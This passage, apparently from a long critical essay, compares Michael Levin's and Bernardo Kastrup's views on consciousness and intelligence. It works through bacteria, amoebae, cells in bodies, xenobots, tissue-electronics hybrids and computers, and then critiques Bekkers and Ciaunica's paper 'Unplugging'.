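Zhang and colleagues concede that there is "no magic" and that everything follows from the rules, but they reply that living things also obey the physics of their parts, and that people may still need other concepts to predict what the whole will do. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a mechanical explanation rules out a mind, since the same reasoning would rule out minds in people. But the study hasn't yet shown that its own results require such concepts, because a count of swaps explains the clustering and a supposed liking for company adds nothing. The researchers do offer one prediction that biologists could test. If stem cells from two flatworm species share a body, it should become a patchwork of islands, each with the character of one species.

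### What Levin claims about consciousness

The sorting study was not designed to detect experience, and it defines intelligence as problem-solving partly to avoid arguments about consciousness. In a note to a half-hour talk, Levin writes that he offers no new theory of consciousness and does not try to support or rule out existing ones. On the Levin Lab site, he also says he has no solution to the hard problem. He explains that it is hard because nobody knows what form a theory's predictions would take. A theory of digestion can predict an amount of acid, but a theory of consciousness would have to predict what something feels like, and a person could receive that prediction only by having the feeling. He therefore thinks people can study consciousness only from within, for instance by merging with the being they want to understand.

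People attribute consciousness to other brains because of how their owners behave, how their cells work and how they are related by evolution, and some researchers add measures of how integrated brain activity is. Levin argues that the same criteria fit many other parts of the body, so anyone who relies on them should take consciousness in those parts seriously. A person's failure to feel what her liver feels is no objection, since she doesn't feel what her neighbour feels either. The argument is reasonable, but it can be no stronger than its criteria, and Kastrup gives most weight to a different criterion, metabolism.

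Levin says he would personally go much further. One of his speculative ideas is that consciousness is what it feels like to be a system that must keep interpreting its own memories. But he doesn't know how closely consciousness tracks intelligence. He thinks Seth is probably right that they are different dimensions, though he suspects some connection. If they can vary independently, we can't infer much about whether a system has experiences from its high place on the axis of persuadability or its large light cone.

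### Amoebae and bacteria

Kastrup also distinguishes between intelligence, experience and self-reflection. In their talk with Watson on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he and Levin disagreed about whether single cells have any self-reflection. Kastrup offered amoebae as proof that higher mental functions were not there from the beginning. He said that amoebae would have existential crises if they could reflect on themselves, but that under a microscope they look for food and flee from danger until they die, and never stop to meditate. Watson was not sure that people would look any different under a microscope.

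Kastrup accepted that such creatures can be intelligent. He thinks a great deal of intelligence is spontaneous, like the savant's, and works without the subject having insight into it. A crocodile that moves into the sun to warm its blood, for example, is pursuing a goal by instinct. He thinks such creatures lack the second copy of an experience that people draw on when they report it. Watson wondered whether the difference between intelligence and reflection depended on how closely one looked. He said that inside the brain of someone who is reflecting, one finds only information flowing round a network, and no part of the flow is reflective. Kastrup agreed that nobody has a satisfying theory of this, but insisted that clinical cases show the difference is real.

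Levin had been wondering what an existential crisis in a single cell would look like, and how anyone would recognise one. He did not claim that all human abilities were there from the start. But he thought some cells might have a very simple form of metacognition, and he gave an example that he credited to Chris Fields, with whom he has written papers:

1. A bacterium measures the sugar around it and swims towards higher concentrations.
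2. Some bacteria also measure the output of their own metabolism.
3. If something has poisoned the sugar, the sugar reading goes up while the metabolic reading gets worse.
4. The metabolic reading then overrides the sugar reading, and the bacterium tumbles and sets off in another direction.

Levin called this "a very primitive version of the metacognitive capacity", because the bacterium is judging its own state rather than the state of the world.

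Kastrup replied that analytic idealism could accommodate the idea, but he was sceptical because he doubted that high-level mental functions had existed from the beginning. Levin had just said he was not claiming that. Kastrup never said whether the metabolic check counts as metacognition. He also argued that idealism accommodates Levin's suggestion more easily than materialism, which allows no mind until there is enough complexity. But a materialist can easily accept that one chemical loop overrides another, and if she doubts that the bacterium feels anything, the loop gives her no reason to change her mind.

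The bacterium probably does not have metacognition in Kastrup's sense. A person who stops eating because she feels sick is responding to her own state, but she need not be thinking about her experience of the food. Her nausea is a separate experience that does not represent that one. Similarly, the bacterium's metabolic reading registers how well the cell is doing and overrides the sugar reading without representing it.

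Kastrup still has more reason than most people to take the example seriously. In his theory, metabolism is what a private mind looks like from outside, so a bacterium that monitors its metabolism is a mind in which one part responds to the state of another. The example also weakens his argument from amoebae. Meditation and existential crises are products of elaborate human self-reflection, and a creature could lack them and still have a simpler form of it. Psychologists who test animals for metacognition look for more basic signs, such as whether an animal that is allowed to skip difficult trials skips the ones it would probably get wrong.

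None of this is evidence about experience. A laptop measures its own temperature and slows its processor when it gets too hot, whatever program is running, which is the same arrangement as in Levin's bacterium. Levin can place the laptop a little way along his scale without saying whether it feels anything. Kastrup would say that the bacterium has experience and the laptop does not, but his reason would be metabolism, not self-monitoring. His amoebae aren't evidence either, because they would look the same under the microscope whether they had experience without reflection, as he believes, or no experience at all.

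### Loops in the universe

Kastrup applied the same distinction to the universe, which he thinks is expanding too fast for signals to complete the loops that reflection needs. Levin's very slow mind would still need those signals to arrive eventually, and Kastrup argued that some never do, because the space they have to cross grows faster than light can cross it.

The physics supports a narrower conclusion than the one Kastrup drew, because only regions that are far enough apart lose contact for good. Gravity holds a galaxy together against the expansion of the universe, so signals can keep passing back and forth within it. Human metacognition, as Kastrup describes it, needs a loop between only two areas of the brain. He would therefore need another reason to rule out reflection in a galaxy-sized part of the universal mind.

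Kastrup may have conceded too much when he agreed that the theorem about entanglement applies only to external observers. Under the theorem, nothing anyone does to one of two entangled particles changes the probabilities of the results when the other is measured on its own. This holds for any part of a system, including part of a mind. Entanglement therefore cannot help one region of the universe register what another is doing, whether or not an outsider is watching.

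Levin's suggestion is more plausible if the universe has no separate regions from its own point of view. Kastrup himself raised this possibility, drawing on Bohm's idea of an "implicate order" that underlies the world of separate things. Nothing is spread out in space at that level, so information has no distance to travel. Kastrup also allowed that the visible universe might be an incomplete image of the universal mind, and that the loops might close where no instrument can detect them. In that case, no observation could count against a self-reflecting universe, and Levin, who said he was not really pushing the idea, could not investigate it with the experimental methods he otherwise recommends.

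Earlier in the talk, Kastrup had said that according to integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness, even a unified experience requires loops, and metacognition requires something more. If the same is true of the universe, then without loops it lacks a single point of view as well as self-reflection. That is a more serious problem for Kastrup, because his theory requires the universe to be a subject. He could answer that the universal mind is one by nature and needs nothing to unify it, but then he could no longer assume that it needs loops to reflect.

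## Four hard cases: a cell in a body, a xenobot, a hybrid and a computer

A human body contains trillions of metabolising cells, yet a person seems to be one subject. This raises a question similar to whether the universe has a single point of view, which nobody can test, but on a scale that biologists can study.

### A cell in a body

A neuron breaks down ATP for energy, transcribes its genes and folds proteins, just as an amoeba does. If metabolism is what a private mind looks like from outside, we might expect each neuron to have one. But Kastrup says in his essay for Scientific American that there is nothing it feels like to be a single neuron, "at least as far as you can assess through introspection". Introspection couldn't detect a private mind in a neuron or a liver, even if one existed.

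Kastrup gave a stronger reason in 2023, in Demystifying Science's *Foundational Reality of Minds*. Engineers make a car's parts separately and then put them together, whereas a human body starts as one fertilised cell and gains internal structure by dividing. Kastrup says he is still the same undivided organism he was as that cell. He compares his liver cells to brushstrokes in a painting, which people single out and name for convenience. He thinks anyone who asks what it is like to be a liver cell is mistaking a name for a thing.

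Identical twins are a problem for this argument. They come from one fertilised cell, but they can't both be the same organism as that cell, because they are two different organisms. Cells can also outlive the body they came from. Laboratories still grow descendants of the cancer cells that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. Kastrup describes cancer as what happens when an organism stops being a unit, so he could say that these cells now have minds of their own. But they also metabolised before they broke away. An observer therefore can't tell from metabolism alone which living things are subjects, and Kastrup also needs a rule about what counts as a whole.

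That rule determines what happens to a free-living cell that joins a body. Anastasia Bendebury, the biologist who co-hosts the podcast, raised the case of slime moulds, whose cells live alone until food runs short and then crawl together into something like a small slug. Kastrup responded with the Portuguese man-of-war, which he called a colony whose members may each have an inner life. On this view, a cell keeps its private mind when it joins a colony, but a sperm and an egg lose theirs when they fuse because they stop existing as separate cells.

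The man-of-war is a poor example for him because it grows from a single fertilised egg by budding, so by his rule it should be one organism. Many coral colonies, his other example, also grow by budding from one founding polyp.

For Levin, a cell and the body it belongs to can both be intelligent. He told Scientific American that "all intelligence is really collective intelligence", because every thinking thing is made of parts. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, he describes how the tail of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, slowly turns into a limb when researchers graft it onto the animal's side. The cells at the tail's tip become fingers, although nothing is wrong in their immediate surroundings. Levin concludes that the group is working towards a goal that no single cell has. In his interview with Thought Economics, he calls the electrical signalling that binds cells together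 in this way "cognitive glue".

Kastrup can accept the axolotl result, since he too thinks a growing body follows a unified plan. The experiment shows that a whole can direct its parts, but not whether the parts feel anything. The same is true of his own evidence, the placebo effect. He argued that sham knee surgery can relieve pain because a person is a whole without real parts. In a trial of 180 patients that Bendebury looked up, sham surgery worked as well as the real operation, but neither helped much. Even a strong placebo effect would require only that the brain can influence the knee, which it does through nerves and hormones.

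Kastrup and Levin therefore disagree about what a boundary does. Kastrup told Watson on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that a boundary in the universal mind immediately creates two alters, because whatever is outside it is an alter too. For Levin, a cell can be a self and also belong to a larger one. He has written about the "computational boundary" of a self, so the organiser's joke at Adventures in Awareness that Levin sees no boundaries is misleading. In his view, boundaries can move as cells connect and disconnect, and one can lie inside another.

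The boundaries Kastrup draws between minds are also less definite than he usually suggests. He told Demystifying Science that conjoined twins have partly separate minds, and that one can sometimes taste what is in the other's mouth. He had recently discussed such mixtures with a biologist "from Harvard" called Michael, probably Levin, who is affiliated with Harvard's Wyss Institute. Michael had pointed out that he could take two organisms and scramble them together. Kastrup replied, correctly, that this doesn't show either was a compound to begin with, but his reply leaves open how many subjects there are afterwards.

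### Xenobots

Xenobots raise that question in practice. Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard, Levin and their colleagues described the first ones in 2020. A computer program tried out many body shapes in simulation and kept those that moved best. The researchers then pooled loose cells from frog embryos, let them stick together and cut the lump into shape under a microscope. Skin cells held the body together, and contracting heart cells pushed it along. Each xenobot was less than a millimetre across and closed up again when cut.

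In 2021, the group reported an easier method. They cut a piece of tissue that would have become skin from a frog embryo and left it in salty water, where it rounded up and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that let it swim. Later that year they put swimmers of about 3,000 cells each into dishes of loose frog cells. The swimmers pushed the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least about 50 cells became new swimmers. The process usually stopped after one or two rounds, but swimmers with a computer-designed C shape kept it going for up to four.

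In 2025, Vaibhav Pai and colleagues reported that hundreds of genes were more active in xenobots than in frog embryos of the same age. Some of these genes are involved in sensing sound, and the researchers found that vibrations changed how the xenobots moved. Haleh Fotowat and colleagues added cells that develop into neurons. The neurons grew connections, and the resulting "neurobots" swam in more complex patterns than ordinary xenobots.

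Levin told Thought Economics that his group had not altered the cells' genome or added circuits or scaffolding, but had only removed the neighbouring cells that normally restrain them. Because there had never been xenobots before, evolution cannot have selected cells for making good ones, and he asks where their abilities come from. Their ability to move is less mysterious than he implies, because the skin of a frog embryo already has cilia that move fluid across its surface. When a piece of that skin floats freely, the cilia, which evolution shaped, move the whole piece, although evolution did not shape its round body.

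The piles are also weak evidence of a goal, because anything that moves through a dish of sticky cells may sweep some of them together. If obstructed swimmers found another way to build piles, that would be better evidence. Wound closure is more impressive by Levin's standards, because the body returns to an earlier state after a disturbance.

Kastrup has no known public statement about xenobots, so his verdict has to be inferred from his criterion. Their artificial origin shouldn't exclude them, since he would accept even life made from scratch, and xenobots consist of cells that were alive from the start. The harder question is whether the subject is the xenobot or each of its cells. His distinction between growing and being assembled gives different answers for different xenobots:

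| Type | How it forms | What Kastrup's distinction implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sculpted xenobot | Loose cells stick together and researchers cut them to shape | A colony, whose cells may each be a subject |
| Swimming xenobot | A piece of one embryo rounds up and grows cilia | Possibly a single subject |
| Swimmer's offspring | Swimmers push loose cells into a pile | A colony again |

A swimming xenobot and its offspring can look and behave much alike, yet one might be a single subject and the other many subjects. That is hard to reconcile with Kastrup's claim that a private mind has a characteristic outward appearance. By that claim, if the two look the same at every scale, they should contain the same number of minds.

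Kastrup could avoid this by asking how closely a xenobot's cells work together now, rather than how they came together. He already says that a fertilised egg has a unified metabolism. But his question would then become partly experimental, and he would need Levin's methods to answer it, such as measuring the signals between cells or testing whether the whole body reacts to an injury in one place. Those measurements would still not show how many subjects there are. Levin can say that a xenobot has goals at several levels at once, but his scale does not show whether cutting a xenobot hurts one subject, thousands or none.

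### Hybrids of living tissue and electronics

Levin thinks hybrids undermine any sharp distinction between life and machines. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, he argues that living tissue readily works with engineered material, so engineers can add it to a body at almost any level and in any amount. This allows a graded series from an ordinary person to something almost entirely artificial. He concludes that we need theories of how one kind of being changes into another, not sharp categories. He told Thought Economics that he had warned a group of mental health professionals to expect cyborgs and hybrids among their clients.

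The argument works well against using the words "human" and "machine" to decide how to treat someone. A woman with a cochlear implant is no less a subject because of it, and it would be absurd to start doubting that she is one at the tenth implant or the hundredth. But here, as in Levin's argument from development, gradual change can still produce a real difference. Death, for example, is gradual, since cells go on dying for hours after the heart stops, but it ends with a body that is not alive at all.

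Kastrup made a similar point about viruses, which he said come close to metabolising without doing so. He thinks their status is debatable, but that such cases occupy only a tiny area between the living and the non-living. With a hybrid, he would presumably count the living tissue as a subject and the electronics as its equipment. He told Demystifying Science that people are already bionic, because they wear glasses and talk to each other across oceans by computer.

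A series that replaces the tissue itself is harder for him. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. If a subject has a definite boundary, one particular replacement must end the subject. This is less strange if, as Bekkers and Ciaunica hold, a system either is a subject or isn't, but a subject's experience can be more or less rich. The patient's experience could then fade gradually over thousands of operations before a single replacement ended the subject.

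Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that the patient would feel increasingly detached from her own thoughts while her behaviour stayed the same, until only "a speaking automaton" was left. They call this prediction falsifiable, because a patient who behaved normally and reported no change would count against it. But reporting is behaviour, so if the chips do everything the neurons did, the patient will say she feels fine whether or not her experience has faded. Their theory therefore predicts the same report that they say would refute it.

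As indirect evidence, they cite amputees, 90 to 98 per cent of whom have vivid sensations of a missing limb. One prosthesis user described wearing it as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But ordinary prostheses don't reproduce the nerve signals of the limb they replace, so the fact that they feel foreign tells us little about chips that reproduce every signal.

Some hybrids already exist. In 2022, the company Cortical Labs reported that it had connected about 800,000 living human or mouse neurons to a simulated game of Pong, and that the neurons played better with feedback. Levin would study the neurons and the electronics together, because the combination learns the game. By Kastrup's criterion, only the neurons could be subjects. They might count as a colony, because technicians put them in the dish as separate cells, and in that case the system that plays Pong would not be a subject.

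### Computers and Platonic space

A computer has no living tissue that could count as the subject. Levin still doesn't rule it out, partly because of his explanation of where a xenobot's abilities come from. He proposes that some patterns exist independently of the physical world, as many mathematicians believe numbers do. For example, an engineer who fixes two angles of a triangular frame gets the third without designing it. Levin proposes that this Platonic space of patterns also contains body shapes, ways of behaving and kinds of mind. In his view, a body or machine acts as an interface through which such a pattern can "ingress", his word for entering the physical world. He thinks a mind relates to its brain much as mathematics relates to physical objects. Because the interface doesn't have to be alive, a computer could be one too.

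The triangle shows that a designer can get more than she put in. It doesn't show that there is a separate realm, since philosophers who deny that numbers exist accept the same geometry. It also doesn't show that minds are like angles. Levin told Thought Economics that the only problem with "God did it" as an explanation is that it suggests no next experiment. That is a good test for the Platonic space proposal too. He would say the proposal passes because it suggests building new kinds of body and mapping what they can do. But biologists could make that map without believing in the realm. The proposal would be more credible if biologists could use it to predict what an untried body would do.

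Levin is more cautious about today's AI than his theory might suggest. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, he says that people won't resolve the ethical problems of AI while they treat brains as privileged and consciousness as all or nothing. He told Thought Economics that almost every problem AI raises is an old one. He imagined Neanderthals debating whether the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was a disaster, an improvement or a chance to interbreed, and he didn't say which of them was right. In these remarks, he doesn't claim that any current system is conscious. His work on sorting algorithms suggests that he would be more interested in a chatbot's unplanned abilities than in its statements about its feelings.

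Kastrup could accept Levin's patterns and still refuse to count a computer as a subject. He told Watson on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that the universal mind may contain "archetypal templates", inborn tendencies that could have influenced evolution. An idealist could treat Platonic space as part of that mind. But a pattern could enter a computer without giving it a point of view, just as a steel frame can be triangular without having one.

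Kastrup told Demystifying Science that belief in conscious machines comes from "womb envy", a wish among male researchers to create life as women do. Even if he were right about their motives, the belief could still be true.

### How *Unplugging* uses both men

Bekkers and Ciaunica's *Unplugging* appeared in January 2026 and later in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference. It opens with a choice between two systems that share one plug: an AI that says it is conscious and afraid to die, and an incubator that keeps a premature baby alive. Bekkers and Ciaunica would unplug the AI, but so would most physicalists, so the example doesn't favour idealism.

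They think Kastrup has shown only a correlation between minds and metabolism, and they want to show that the connection is necessary. They argue that a subject must keep itself distinct from its surroundings, that everything tends to decay, and that only a system that continually produces its own components can maintain such a boundary. But a pebble can keep its shape for thousands of years without producing anything. They would answer that a pebble's edge is not the edge of a self. That may be so, but then they need a reason other than decay to think that only self-production makes a self.

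Their examples of a natural boundary, the cell membrane and the immune system, also raise the problem of the cell again, because a membrane surrounds one cell and an immune system protects a whole body. They accept both, and describe organs and cells as smaller intelligences nested within the organism. This is much closer to Levin than to Kastrup, who says that his liver cells have no inner life of their own.

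They also use Levin's work inconsistently. They cite it to support their claim about living systems, but they also list him among their opponents and concede that his view "fully supports substrate independence", the idea that a mind does not depend on any particular material. That concession is accurate, since Levin told Thought Economics that his group finds cognitive abilities in many systems, only some of which people would call alive, and that he isn't interested in drawing the line. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, he reports that even networks of chemicals can show at least six kinds of learning, including the kind Pavlov found in dogs.

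Bekkers and Ciaunica can reasonably accept Levin's experiments and reject his interpretation. They object, for instance, that he doesn't explain how a non-physical pattern could affect a physical body, and they propose that his Platonic space is simply what the universal field has the potential to do. But finding problem-solving in frog cells and flatworms can't show that everything else lacks it.

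Kastrup does not fully support Bekkers and Ciaunica either. They say that he leaves open the possibility of non-biological subjects and that they rule it out. But they are more permissive than he is in one respect, because they allow that a silicon system that truly produced itself would be a new form of life and so a candidate for being a subject. Kastrup told Demystifying Science that machines might one day repair themselves, reproduce, evolve and run a civilisation on another planet, and that there would still be no reason to think they had any inner life. If those machines also mined their own ore and made all their own components, Bekkers and Ciaunica would have to consider whether the machines were alive, and Kastrup would have to decide how much metabolism can vary.
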